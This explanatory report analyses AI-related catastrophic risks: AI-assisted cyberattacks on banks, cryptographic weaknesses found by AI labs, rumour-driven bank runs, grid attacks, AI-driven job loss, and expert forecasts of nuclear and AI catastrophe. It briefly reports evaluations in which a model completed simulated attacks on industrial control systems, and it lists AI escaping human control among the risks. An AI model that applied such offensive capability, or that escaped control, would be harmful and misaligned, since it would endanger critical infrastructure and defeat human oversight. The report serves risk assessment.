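Supervisors have mostly asked banks to speed up familiar security work. In July the ECB told the chief executives of large banks to assess their weaknesses, rank their most important computer systems and submit action plans by 31 October (Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*). Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's board, said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*). The European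 Banking Authority recommends realistic attack tests, quicker detection and better recovery (EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026).

The ECB found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders in its latest review, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. These deficiencies can range from incomplete paperwork to serious security flaws, so the figure does not show how many banks hackers could disable.

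### The case for the defenders

Defenders are already using AI to find and fix flaws in their own code. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. Researchers across the industry reported almost 20 critical flaws a day in the spring of 2026, up from about 10 a day from 2022 to 2025. Some of that increase reflects growth in the software industry, and nobody knows whether the count will fall once the older flaws are gone.

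Early access programmes try to give defenders a head start. SC Media reports that about 200 organisations could use Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing before the company released Fable, a public version that blocks hacking requests or passes them to a weaker model. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The head start lasts only months, because downloadable models soon catch up. It most helps companies that maintain widely used software, because one fix from them protects thousands of customers.

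Flaws still have to be fixed once they are found. A bank that installs updates within hours has little time to test them, and the CrowdStrike failure showed how much damage a bad update can do. Old banking systems are especially hard to fix because some no longer have a supplier to do it. The ESRB expects AI to favour attackers in the short to medium term and defenders in the long run. That seems plausible for large banks and software companies, but much less certain for small organisations that rarely update their software.

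### The weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Banks depend on cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. An attacker who could forge the digital signatures on payment orders or software updates would not need to find a flaw in each bank's software, because computers would accept the forgeries as genuine.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

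The companies say the findings do not immediately threaten the public, but they don't explain in detail why. They have restricted access to the work, so an attacker would first have to steal or reproduce it. A mathematical weakness does not always lead to a practical attack, since it may only turn an impossible calculation into one that requires enormous computing power. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The United States has also already published replacement standards, called post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rely on mathematics that the findings do not affect.

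According to The Record, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

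American officials had sounded less calm three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both assessments can be true because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, which matters far more for military secrets than for a card payment.

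The greater danger is that someone else finds the same weaknesses before everyone has replaced the old cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's earlier target for completing the change nationwide was 2035, and banks have to update cash machines, payment terminals and decades-old software as well as websites. If a hostile state found a practical attack in 2028, many of those systems would probably still be vulnerable. Authorities could disconnect the weakest ones, but doing so would interrupt payments.

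### Bank runs started by AI-made rumours

Even a sound bank can fail in a run, because it has lent out or invested most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once. Rumours have started runs without AI. In June 2014, after messages claimed that a large Bulgarian bank was in trouble, customers withdrew around €400 million within hours. The government arranged emergency credit and the run ended.

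A British survey published in 2025 by the research groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper suggests that AI-made rumours could also lead people to pull their money out of a bank. The groups showed about 500 people AI-written claims that their bank was unsafe. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said somewhat likely. The survey probably overstates the danger a good deal, because saying you would move your money is easier than doing it, and in a real case the bank, the regulator and the news would contradict the rumour within hours.

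The fastest large run so far was at Silicon Valley Bank in California. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Technology investors warned one another online and by phone, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They asked for another $100 billion the following morning, and regulators closed the bank. Online banking and social media sped up the run, but customers had good reason to leave, because the losses were real and about 94 percent of the deposits were above the $250,000 that the government insured. The run spread to some other American banks until the authorities guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks and offered new emergency loans.

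A fake would therefore do the most harm to a bank that already had hidden losses and many large, uninsured depositors. It would also be more convincing during a cyberattack, when customers who cannot log in have a real reason to worry and the bank may be unable to reach them with a denial. A rumour alone is much less likely to cause a bank to fail if its deposits are mostly insured, because most customers would lose nothing by waiting.

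### Power grids and damage beyond finance

A long blackout would be worse than a payment failure because almost everything else needs electricity. Card terminals stop at once, and phone masts often last only hours on batteries. Water pumps, fuel stations and hospitals depend on generators, which must be refuelled. In February 2021 a winter storm forced Texas to cut power to millions of people for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid came within minutes of a complete collapse that could have taken weeks to repair.

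AI has made some progress in attacking the industrial control systems that power grids use. In AISI's tests, a version of Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated attack on such a system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A real grid has many of these systems from different makers, and staff who can take over by hand.

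Known cyberattacks on power grids have caused short blackouts or none. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within six hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in 2016. In December 2025 intruders damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. Accidents have caused much larger blackouts. In 2003 a software bug hid a growing problem from operators in Ohio, and 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them for less than two days.

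To cause a global catastrophe, attackers would have to keep the power off for weeks or months in several parts of the world. They would have to destroy large transformers or generators, because engineers can restart equipment that has only been switched off. New transformers can take two to four years to arrive. Many machines have protective devices that disconnect them before they are damaged, and attackers would have to defeat these in hundreds of places at about the same time. Ukraine has avoided a permanent national blackout through repairs, imports and planned power cuts, even though Russian missiles and drones have destroyed far more of its power system than any known hack has.

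AI could make the break-ins easier, but it would not remove these physical obstacles before 2031. A state capable of such an attack would expect retaliation, so it would be most likely to try one during a war. The victim might then respond with more than hacking, and if both sides had nuclear weapons, that response could be more dangerous than the blackout. Spare transformers and workers who can run a substation by hand would limit the damage however the attackers got in.

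## Mass job loss and falling demand

AI might damage the economy by working well enough to replace large numbers of workers. Those workers would have less to spend, and the companies that sell to them might then cut jobs too. In February 2026, a fictional account of this process spread widely among investors and may have moved share prices.

### The crisis that Citrini imagined

The account was *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini Research, an investment research firm, wrote it as a memo dated June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction.

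In the scenario, AI coding tools become good enough in late 2025 for companies to build software they used to rent. Software firms lose income and dismiss staff. They spend part of the savings on more AI to avoid falling behind, and other companies with many office workers do the same. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

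The dismissed workers find worse jobs or none. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that existing drivers' pay falls. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. Companies that sell to these people lose sales, so they cut costs by replacing more staff with AI. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, lower interest rates eventually revive construction, and companies raise production to refill empty warehouses, but here the cause is AI, which continues to improve.

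Debt then makes the slump worse. Private lenders had financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. In 2027 these loans start to default, which hurts the life insurers that hold them. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Some borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on mortgages they took out when they had better jobs, though a full mortgage crisis is still only a threat.

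Citrini published the essay on a Sunday, and the next day the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points, or less than 2 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman also thought the essay might have contributed, but he pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that investors were already nervous about new tariffs and a possible war with Iran.

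The scenario's imagined figures are bad, but the United States has seen similar ones. Unemployment there reached 10.0 percent in October 2009 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, and share prices fell by 57 percent in the 2008 crisis. The scenario as written is therefore a severe recession. It would become a global catastrophe only if nothing stopped the loop of job losses and falling demand.

### How much spending would disappear

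A rough calculation gives the size of the first round of lost spending. Suppose that wages are 60 percent of a country's income and the rest goes to the owners of companies. AI then lets companies cut the wage bill by 5 percent while producing as much as before, which moves 3 percent of the country's income from workers to owners. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, and owners spend 40 cents:

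change in spending = −(3% × 0.90) + (3% × 0.40) = −1.5% of income

Other things would change as well. The table shows how much each of four reactions would add to spending, again with assumed numbers.

| Reaction | Assumption | Added spending, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Companies pass on half of the savings, and customers spend 80 percent of what they gain | 0.6% |
| New investment | Companies invest more at home | 0.5% |
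| Lower interest rates | The central bank cuts rates by one percentage point | 0.5% |
| Transfers | The government borrows to replace 40 percent of the lost wages | 1.1% |

Together these would add 2.7 percent, so spending would be 1.2 percent higher than before the job losses. Transfers and one of the other three would close the gap. If the government taxed owners instead of borrowing, transfers would add only 0.6 percent, because the owners would spend less.

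New investment could be much larger than the table assumes. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American investment in AI hardware has already risen by 2.1 percent of national output since 2022. However, some of it pays for imported chips, and it could stop suddenly if AI companies ran short of money.

People who fear losing their jobs spend less. If everyone who kept their job saved two more cents of each dollar, spending would fall by another 1.1 percent of income. Each fall in spending also reduces somebody else's income, which leads to further cuts. Job losses can also happen faster than policy can offset them, because a company can dismiss staff in a day, whereas a cut in interest rates may take a year or more to have its full effect.

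Citrini's estimate seems to depend heavily on people spending less out of fear. In it, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without) by 3 to 4 percent. Citrini also attributes about 75 percent of this spending to white-collar workers. If 2 percent of them stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from unusually high earners losing their jobs, or from people who kept their jobs but spent less.

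In the calculation, spending falls by 0.3 percent of income for every 1 percent of the wage bill that disappears. If nothing offset the loss, a third of all wages would have to disappear for spending to fall by 10 percent of income.

### Is there really no brake?

Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* points out that the essay makes two separate claims, one about which jobs and industries AI will disrupt and another about what this would do to the whole economy. Krugman was willing to be persuaded of the first but rejected the second. If AI makes some services cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and this replaces the spending lost from dismissed workers. Video rental shops disappeared within a few years without causing a recession.

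Krugman allowed one exception. If the people and companies that lost out were deeply in debt, they would have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this in February. Household debt is still fairly low, but a mortgage payment stays the same when a borrower's pay is cut in half, so debt is the most credible part of Citrini's story. It would take many defaults to threaten the banks, though. If borrowers defaulted on 5 percent of the $13 trillion of American mortgages and lenders lost 30 percent of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $195 billion. Large banks withstood hypothetical losses nearly three times as large in the 2025 stress test.

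In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that even very rapid progress would not leave too little demand, because AI would create "incredible things you can spend your money on". That is a good answer for people who have money, but a weaker one for laid-off workers who already can't pay the rent. Another economist, Brad DeLong, quoted in Barro's newsletter, dismissed the scenario as "a conjuring trick, not an argument".

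The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) wrote the most detailed reply. It disputes Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. Citadel argues that everything sold is also bought, so measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This is correct, but a recession is still possible, because companies that expect fewer customers may produce less than they could, and the accounts would still balance. Citrini's economy eventually shrinks, so the objection applies more to the boom at the start of the scenario than to the slump that follows.

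Citadel argues that a lasting slump would need five things at once: much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of workers, no help from governments, very little new investment, and no limit on computing power. The first two looked unlikely in February. The share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable, and job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier.

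AI has improved a great deal since Citadel wrote, as its progress in hacking tests shows, so it is now easier to imagine AI replacing most of the work in some office jobs. Adoption has been slower. Lichtenberg reports that 25 percent of American workplaces now use AI, and another 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Firms have adopted it somewhat faster than they predicted. But these figures measure only whether a workplace uses AI at all, and Citadel thinks how intensively people use it matters more.

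Citadel also expects computing costs to slow replacement, since heavy use would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. In Citrini's scenario, an AI agent does the product manager's $180,000-a-year job for $200 a month. That is one seventy-fifth of her salary, so the agent would still be far cheaper if computing became ten times more expensive. But an agent that works all day on difficult tasks can use much more computing than a $200 subscription covers, and a later Citadel Securities note, *The Economics of Intelligence*, reports growing attention to the total cost of such work.

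Progress since February has therefore weakened the argument that companies will be slow to replace people. It has barely affected the argument about demand, because profits still get spent, invested or taxed however good the AI is.

### When output rises and wages fall

Some economists take near-complete automation seriously. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models work as many tasks of differing complexity, with machines gradually learning to do the harder ones. In the model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in new equipment.

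Automating some tasks can raise wages while others still need people. If a building project has ten steps and AI makes nine of them almost free, clients order more buildings, and the people who can do the tenth step are in great demand. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the same point: "If you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%". But once a machine can do the tenth step for $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person $40 for it. Output can then soar while wages collapse, because employers can replace any worker with more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can start to fall even before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment creates uses for displaced workers.

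This supports Citrini's fear about wages but not its prediction of a shrinking economy. In the model, owners spend or invest everything they earn, so there is no shortage of demand. The result could still be terrible for people who have no assets and depend on wages.

Britain may have gone through a milder version early in the Industrial Revolution, when output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated. Economists call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Such a pause can ruin many lives even if the economy never collapses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, cites Bank of America analysts who see profits rising relative to wages in the United States today.

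### Jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, mainly because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

The lost jobs are weak evidence of an AI effect. Monthly changes in 2026 have ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs to a gain of 214,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The economy also needs far fewer new jobs than it used to in order to keep unemployment steady. Researchers at the Dallas Fed estimated that it needed about 250,000 a month in 2023 but roughly none by late 2025, mostly because of lower immigration (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Welcome to the new zero’*).

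The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month for all reasons. A monthly count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than weak sales. But neither count includes jobs that companies never advertised because of AI. Using a model meant to include these, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

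AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

AI layoffs could rise quickly in a recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers eventually, with most of the disruption coming when the economy is weak. Routine office and factory jobs disappeared this way during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. If 9 percent of the wage bill vanished at once and for good, spending would fall by 2.7 percent of income before any offsets, based on the calculation above. That would seriously worsen a recession that had already started for another reason, but the drop would still be far smaller than in the Depression.

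### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. It found no widespread job loss up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Older workers had no comparable gap.

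The 19 percent gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer beginners, and some of those who missed out will have found other work. It does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs to AI. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the researchers caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and that the result depends more on the choice of statistical model once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blame high interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. An earlier version of the study, with data to September 2025, found a similar pattern when it excluded technology firms, which is evidence against the second explanation.

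*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no evidence in a government survey that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. It examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and any damage should be easiest to see. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

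Both studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't among the programmers in the payroll data, yet she counts as employed in the survey. The survey also has a much smaller sample, so it could miss a modest effect. AI has most likely made it harder to start some careers without yet putting many people out of work.

Even a high estimate of the effect on demand is small. People aged 22 to 25 are roughly 8 percent of American workers. If 19 percent of them lost their jobs, whether or not AI can do their work, that would be about 1.5 percent of all workers and a smaller share of wages. Spending would fall by less than 0.5 percent of income. The greater harm may come later, if companies have too few experienced staff because they stopped training beginners.

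### Hardship without collapse

About 1.9 million Americans have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. They make up 28 percent of the unemployed, which an economist at the job site Indeed says is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Most states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so many of these people have probably used theirs up. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

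Governments can do a lot about job losses and falling demand. They can extend benefits, pay for retraining, or subsidise wages while companies cut hours instead of staff, as Germany did in 2009. These measures work best if the old jobs come back or similar ones appear. For permanent losses, Citrini imagines a bill that would tax AI computing to support displaced workers, and another that would give households a share of the income from AI. A tax on computing would also make useful applications more expensive, whereas a tax on profits would not discourage any particular use.

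Citrini is right that tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, because governments depend heavily on taxing wages. But in the demand calculation, the owners gain exactly what the workers lose, so there is enough money to compensate the workers in full, though politics could prevent this. Congress approved about $2 trillion of emergency spending within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns in 2020, when almost everyone agreed that the emergency was real and temporary. A slow loss of office jobs might instead lead to years of argument.

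Some countries could not tax the companies that gain from replacing workers with AI, because those companies are abroad. In Citrini's scenario, foreign clients cancel contracts with India's software and outsourcing companies, which export more than $200 billion of services a year, roughly 5 percent of the country's output. The rupee also falls by 18 percent. India would lose the wages, while most of the savings would go to companies in America and Europe. Job losses could more plausibly cause an international crisis this way than through a collapse of American demand, though India could still feed its people and trade with the rest of the world.

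Several observations would show that Citrini's spiral had begun:

| Observation | In the scenario | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefits | 487,000 a week in the third quarter of 2027 | About 195,000 a week |
| Unemployment | 10.2 percent in June 2028 | 4.0 percent |
| Pay compared with prices | Falling behind during 2026 | Pay up 3 percent, prices up 3.7 percent |
| Interest rates | Long-term rates fall from late 2026 as investors expect weak spending | The Fed raised its main rate in September and may do so again on 9 December |

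The first two rows cannot refute a forecast for 2027 and 2028, but the last two cover a period that has already passed. Pay has fallen behind prices, as Citrini imagined. But central banks raise interest rates when they think people are spending too much, not too little. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that most observers expect the December increase.

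Unemployment also rises in an ordinary recession, so it would not be enough to identify the spiral. In a recession, companies with falling sales usually cut spending on staff and equipment together. In the spiral, they would spend more on AI as sales fell, office workers would file most new benefit claims, and borrowers with good credit records would start missing mortgage payments. Lower interest rates would not bring back hiring, even after a year or two.

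## How likely each catastrophe is and what AI adds

Every published probability of a global catastrophe is somebody's judgement, because there are too few past cases to calculate one from. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and AI has not caused a disaster on a global scale. The main surveys cover two groups: experts, who study these dangers professionally, and superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, mostly over short periods.

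### The published estimates

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear war. The survey asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. In a separate sample of 401 Americans, the median was 10 percent.

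The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a stricter threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents considered two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

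| Event | Respondents | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Experts and superforecasters, 2024 | 5% and 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 1% and 0.5% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 0.35% and 0.01% |
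| An AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Experts, 2026 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same by 2100 | Experts, 2026 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Experts and superforecasters, 2026 | 62% and 70% |

Neither the nuclear questions nor the AI questions measure how much risk AI adds. The nuclear questions cover wars from any cause. The AI questions cover AI-related catastrophes, which can include a war that faulty software contributed to but that would have happened anyway. The figures also leave out any catastrophes that AI prevents.

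The total risk from all causes is a better guide. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts that total at 15 percent by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, the AI-related risk is 2 percent and makes up about 30 percent of the total, which implies a total of around 7 percent. Rapid progress would therefore add about 8 percentage points. The comparison is crude because it combines medians from different questions and compares fast AI progress with slow progress instead of with no AI. The totals also include dangers such as engineered diseases and AI escaping human control, so the increase from nuclear war, climate damage and economic collapse is presumably much smaller.

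Estimates for climate and economic catastrophes are scarcer. The $100 billion event in the last row is far too small to count as an economic catastrophe, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. Respondents most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They gave even odds that, if it happened at all, it would happen by 2035.

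Two large expert reviews do not fill the gap. Willis and colleagues compared AI with nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had grown and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They did not give a single probability for AI's part in it. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects without ranking them. They devote chapters to cyberattacks and jobs but none to nuclear war or financial crises, and they dropped the environmental effects that the 2025 edition had covered. They had narrowed the subject to risks from the most capable AI, so the omissions don't imply that they consider these dangers unlikely.

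### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In the nuclear survey, people with high estimates pointed to wars and tension involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. People with low estimates pointed to the long absence of nuclear war and to leaders' strong reasons to avoid one. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange that hit major cities.

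The gap between the two groups seems more likely to come from their starting points than from their beliefs about nuclear strategy. Experts and superforecasters held similar views on how fragile deterrence is and on whether one nuclear strike would lead to another. But superforecasters tend to begin with how often something has happened before, which for nuclear war gives a low number, while experts know the near misses in detail. People who already fear nuclear war are also more likely to choose a career studying it.

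The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 1 to 18.5 percent. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer as well. The third of experts who guessed worst put the risk itself at a median of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the third who guessed best. Some very worried experts may therefore think their view is more common than it is. The sample included few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, not in governments.

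The gap is wider on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other, so missing the other side's arguments does not fully explain the disagreement.

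Even people with similar training can give very different estimates of tiny probabilities, which few people have any practice in telling apart. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

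### How far anyone can check the forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, which gives no clear reason to prefer either group's estimates of catastrophe. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. More answers will be known in 2030, and these may show whether people who predict well over a few years also do so over longer periods, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Nobody knows yet whether that skill extends to predictions about 2100.

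The long peace since 1945 helps less than one might expect. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent throughout, the world would have had a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one:

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

If the yearly risk had been 0.05 percent, the chance of such a long peace would have been 96 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been only 9 percent. The peace is therefore fairly good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 3 percent, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.05 percent, which is a twentieth as large.

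### A ten-year calculation

The nuclear estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. The 2024 survey's 5 percent by 2045 is about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent is about 0.05 percent a year. A group of forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35 percent, and thought the most likely cause would be an accident or a false alarm.

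Small yearly risks add up over time, as the Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out:

P(war within ten years) = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)¹⁰

Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 percent without AI, and AI raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 percent. The ten-year chance then rises by about 0.9 percentage points, from 9.6 to 10.5 percent. The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured AI's effect on the risk.

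| Yearly chance without AI | Ten-year chance without AI | Change if AI cuts the yearly chance by a tenth | Change if AI raises it by a tenth | Change if AI raises it by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | −0.92 points | +0.91 points | +4.5 points |
| 0.25% | 2.5% | −0.24 points | +0.24 points | +1.2 points |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | −0.05 points | +0.05 points | +0.25 points |

Over five years, the changes would be roughly half as large. The baseline matters as much as AI's effect on it. Raising a 1 percent risk by a tenth adds 0.1 percentage points, while raising a 0.05 percent risk by half adds only 0.025. Even the smaller increases can matter because a nuclear war could kill so many people. An extra 0.24 percentage points of risk over the decade means 24,000 more deaths on average if the war would kill 10 million people, and 2.4 million more if it would kill a billion.

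The 2024 survey gives some hints about which column is realistic. The median expert thought that a policy of assessing the risks of AI would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 7 percent. Taken literally, this means that they attribute at least that much of the risk to AI, though such an assessment might also uncover weaknesses unrelated to AI. But the median participant thought that the risk would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect.

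The survey also allows a rough calculation for mistaken launches. The median expert gave a 1.3 percent chance of one by 2030, and thought that it would triple the chance of catastrophe, from 5 to 15 percent. Without a mistaken launch, the chance would then be about 4.87 percent. If AI doubled the chance of a mistaken launch to 2.6 percent, the overall risk would be:

0.026 × 15% + 0.974 × 4.87% ≈ 5.13%

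That is a rise of 0.13 percentage points, or about a fortieth of the original risk. The figure is low partly because it covers only mistakes before 2030, while the catastrophe could happen up to 2045. It also leaves out wars that begin because bad AI-made intelligence worsened a crisis. The result depends heavily on the tripling, and the experts disagreed about its size. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1.3 to 18.5 times the risk.

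### How one danger could lead to another

The links between the dangers are easiest to trace in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Even a war that stayed conventional could stop the supply of new AI chips. Data-centre developers would then still owe their full debts on half-empty buildings, and carmakers and phone companies would run short of parts.

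Some forecasters already study these risks together. Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) has 80 forecasting questions on US-China tension, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of nearly 450 experts in late 2025, includes a scenario for the next decade in which a war over Taiwan threatens to become a world war.

Economic collapse can also contribute to war. A government in a slump may provoke a foreign enemy to distract its voters, or lose power to a more aggressive party. The best-known example is the Depression, when the Nazi party's share of the German vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. The economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870, and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average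 after a financial crisis. They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions.

Votes for extremists do not by themselves make a war between major powers likely. The 2008 financial crisis led to no such war, and no slump explains the outbreak of the First World War. A slump also leaves governments with less money for fighting. For decades, political scientists have tested whether leaders start wars to distract the public from problems at home, with inconsistent results. The evidence that slumps lead to war is somewhat stronger for civil wars in poor countries. In a 2004 study of 41 African countries, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti found that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth made civil conflict about 50% more likely the following year, though later researchers disputed this.

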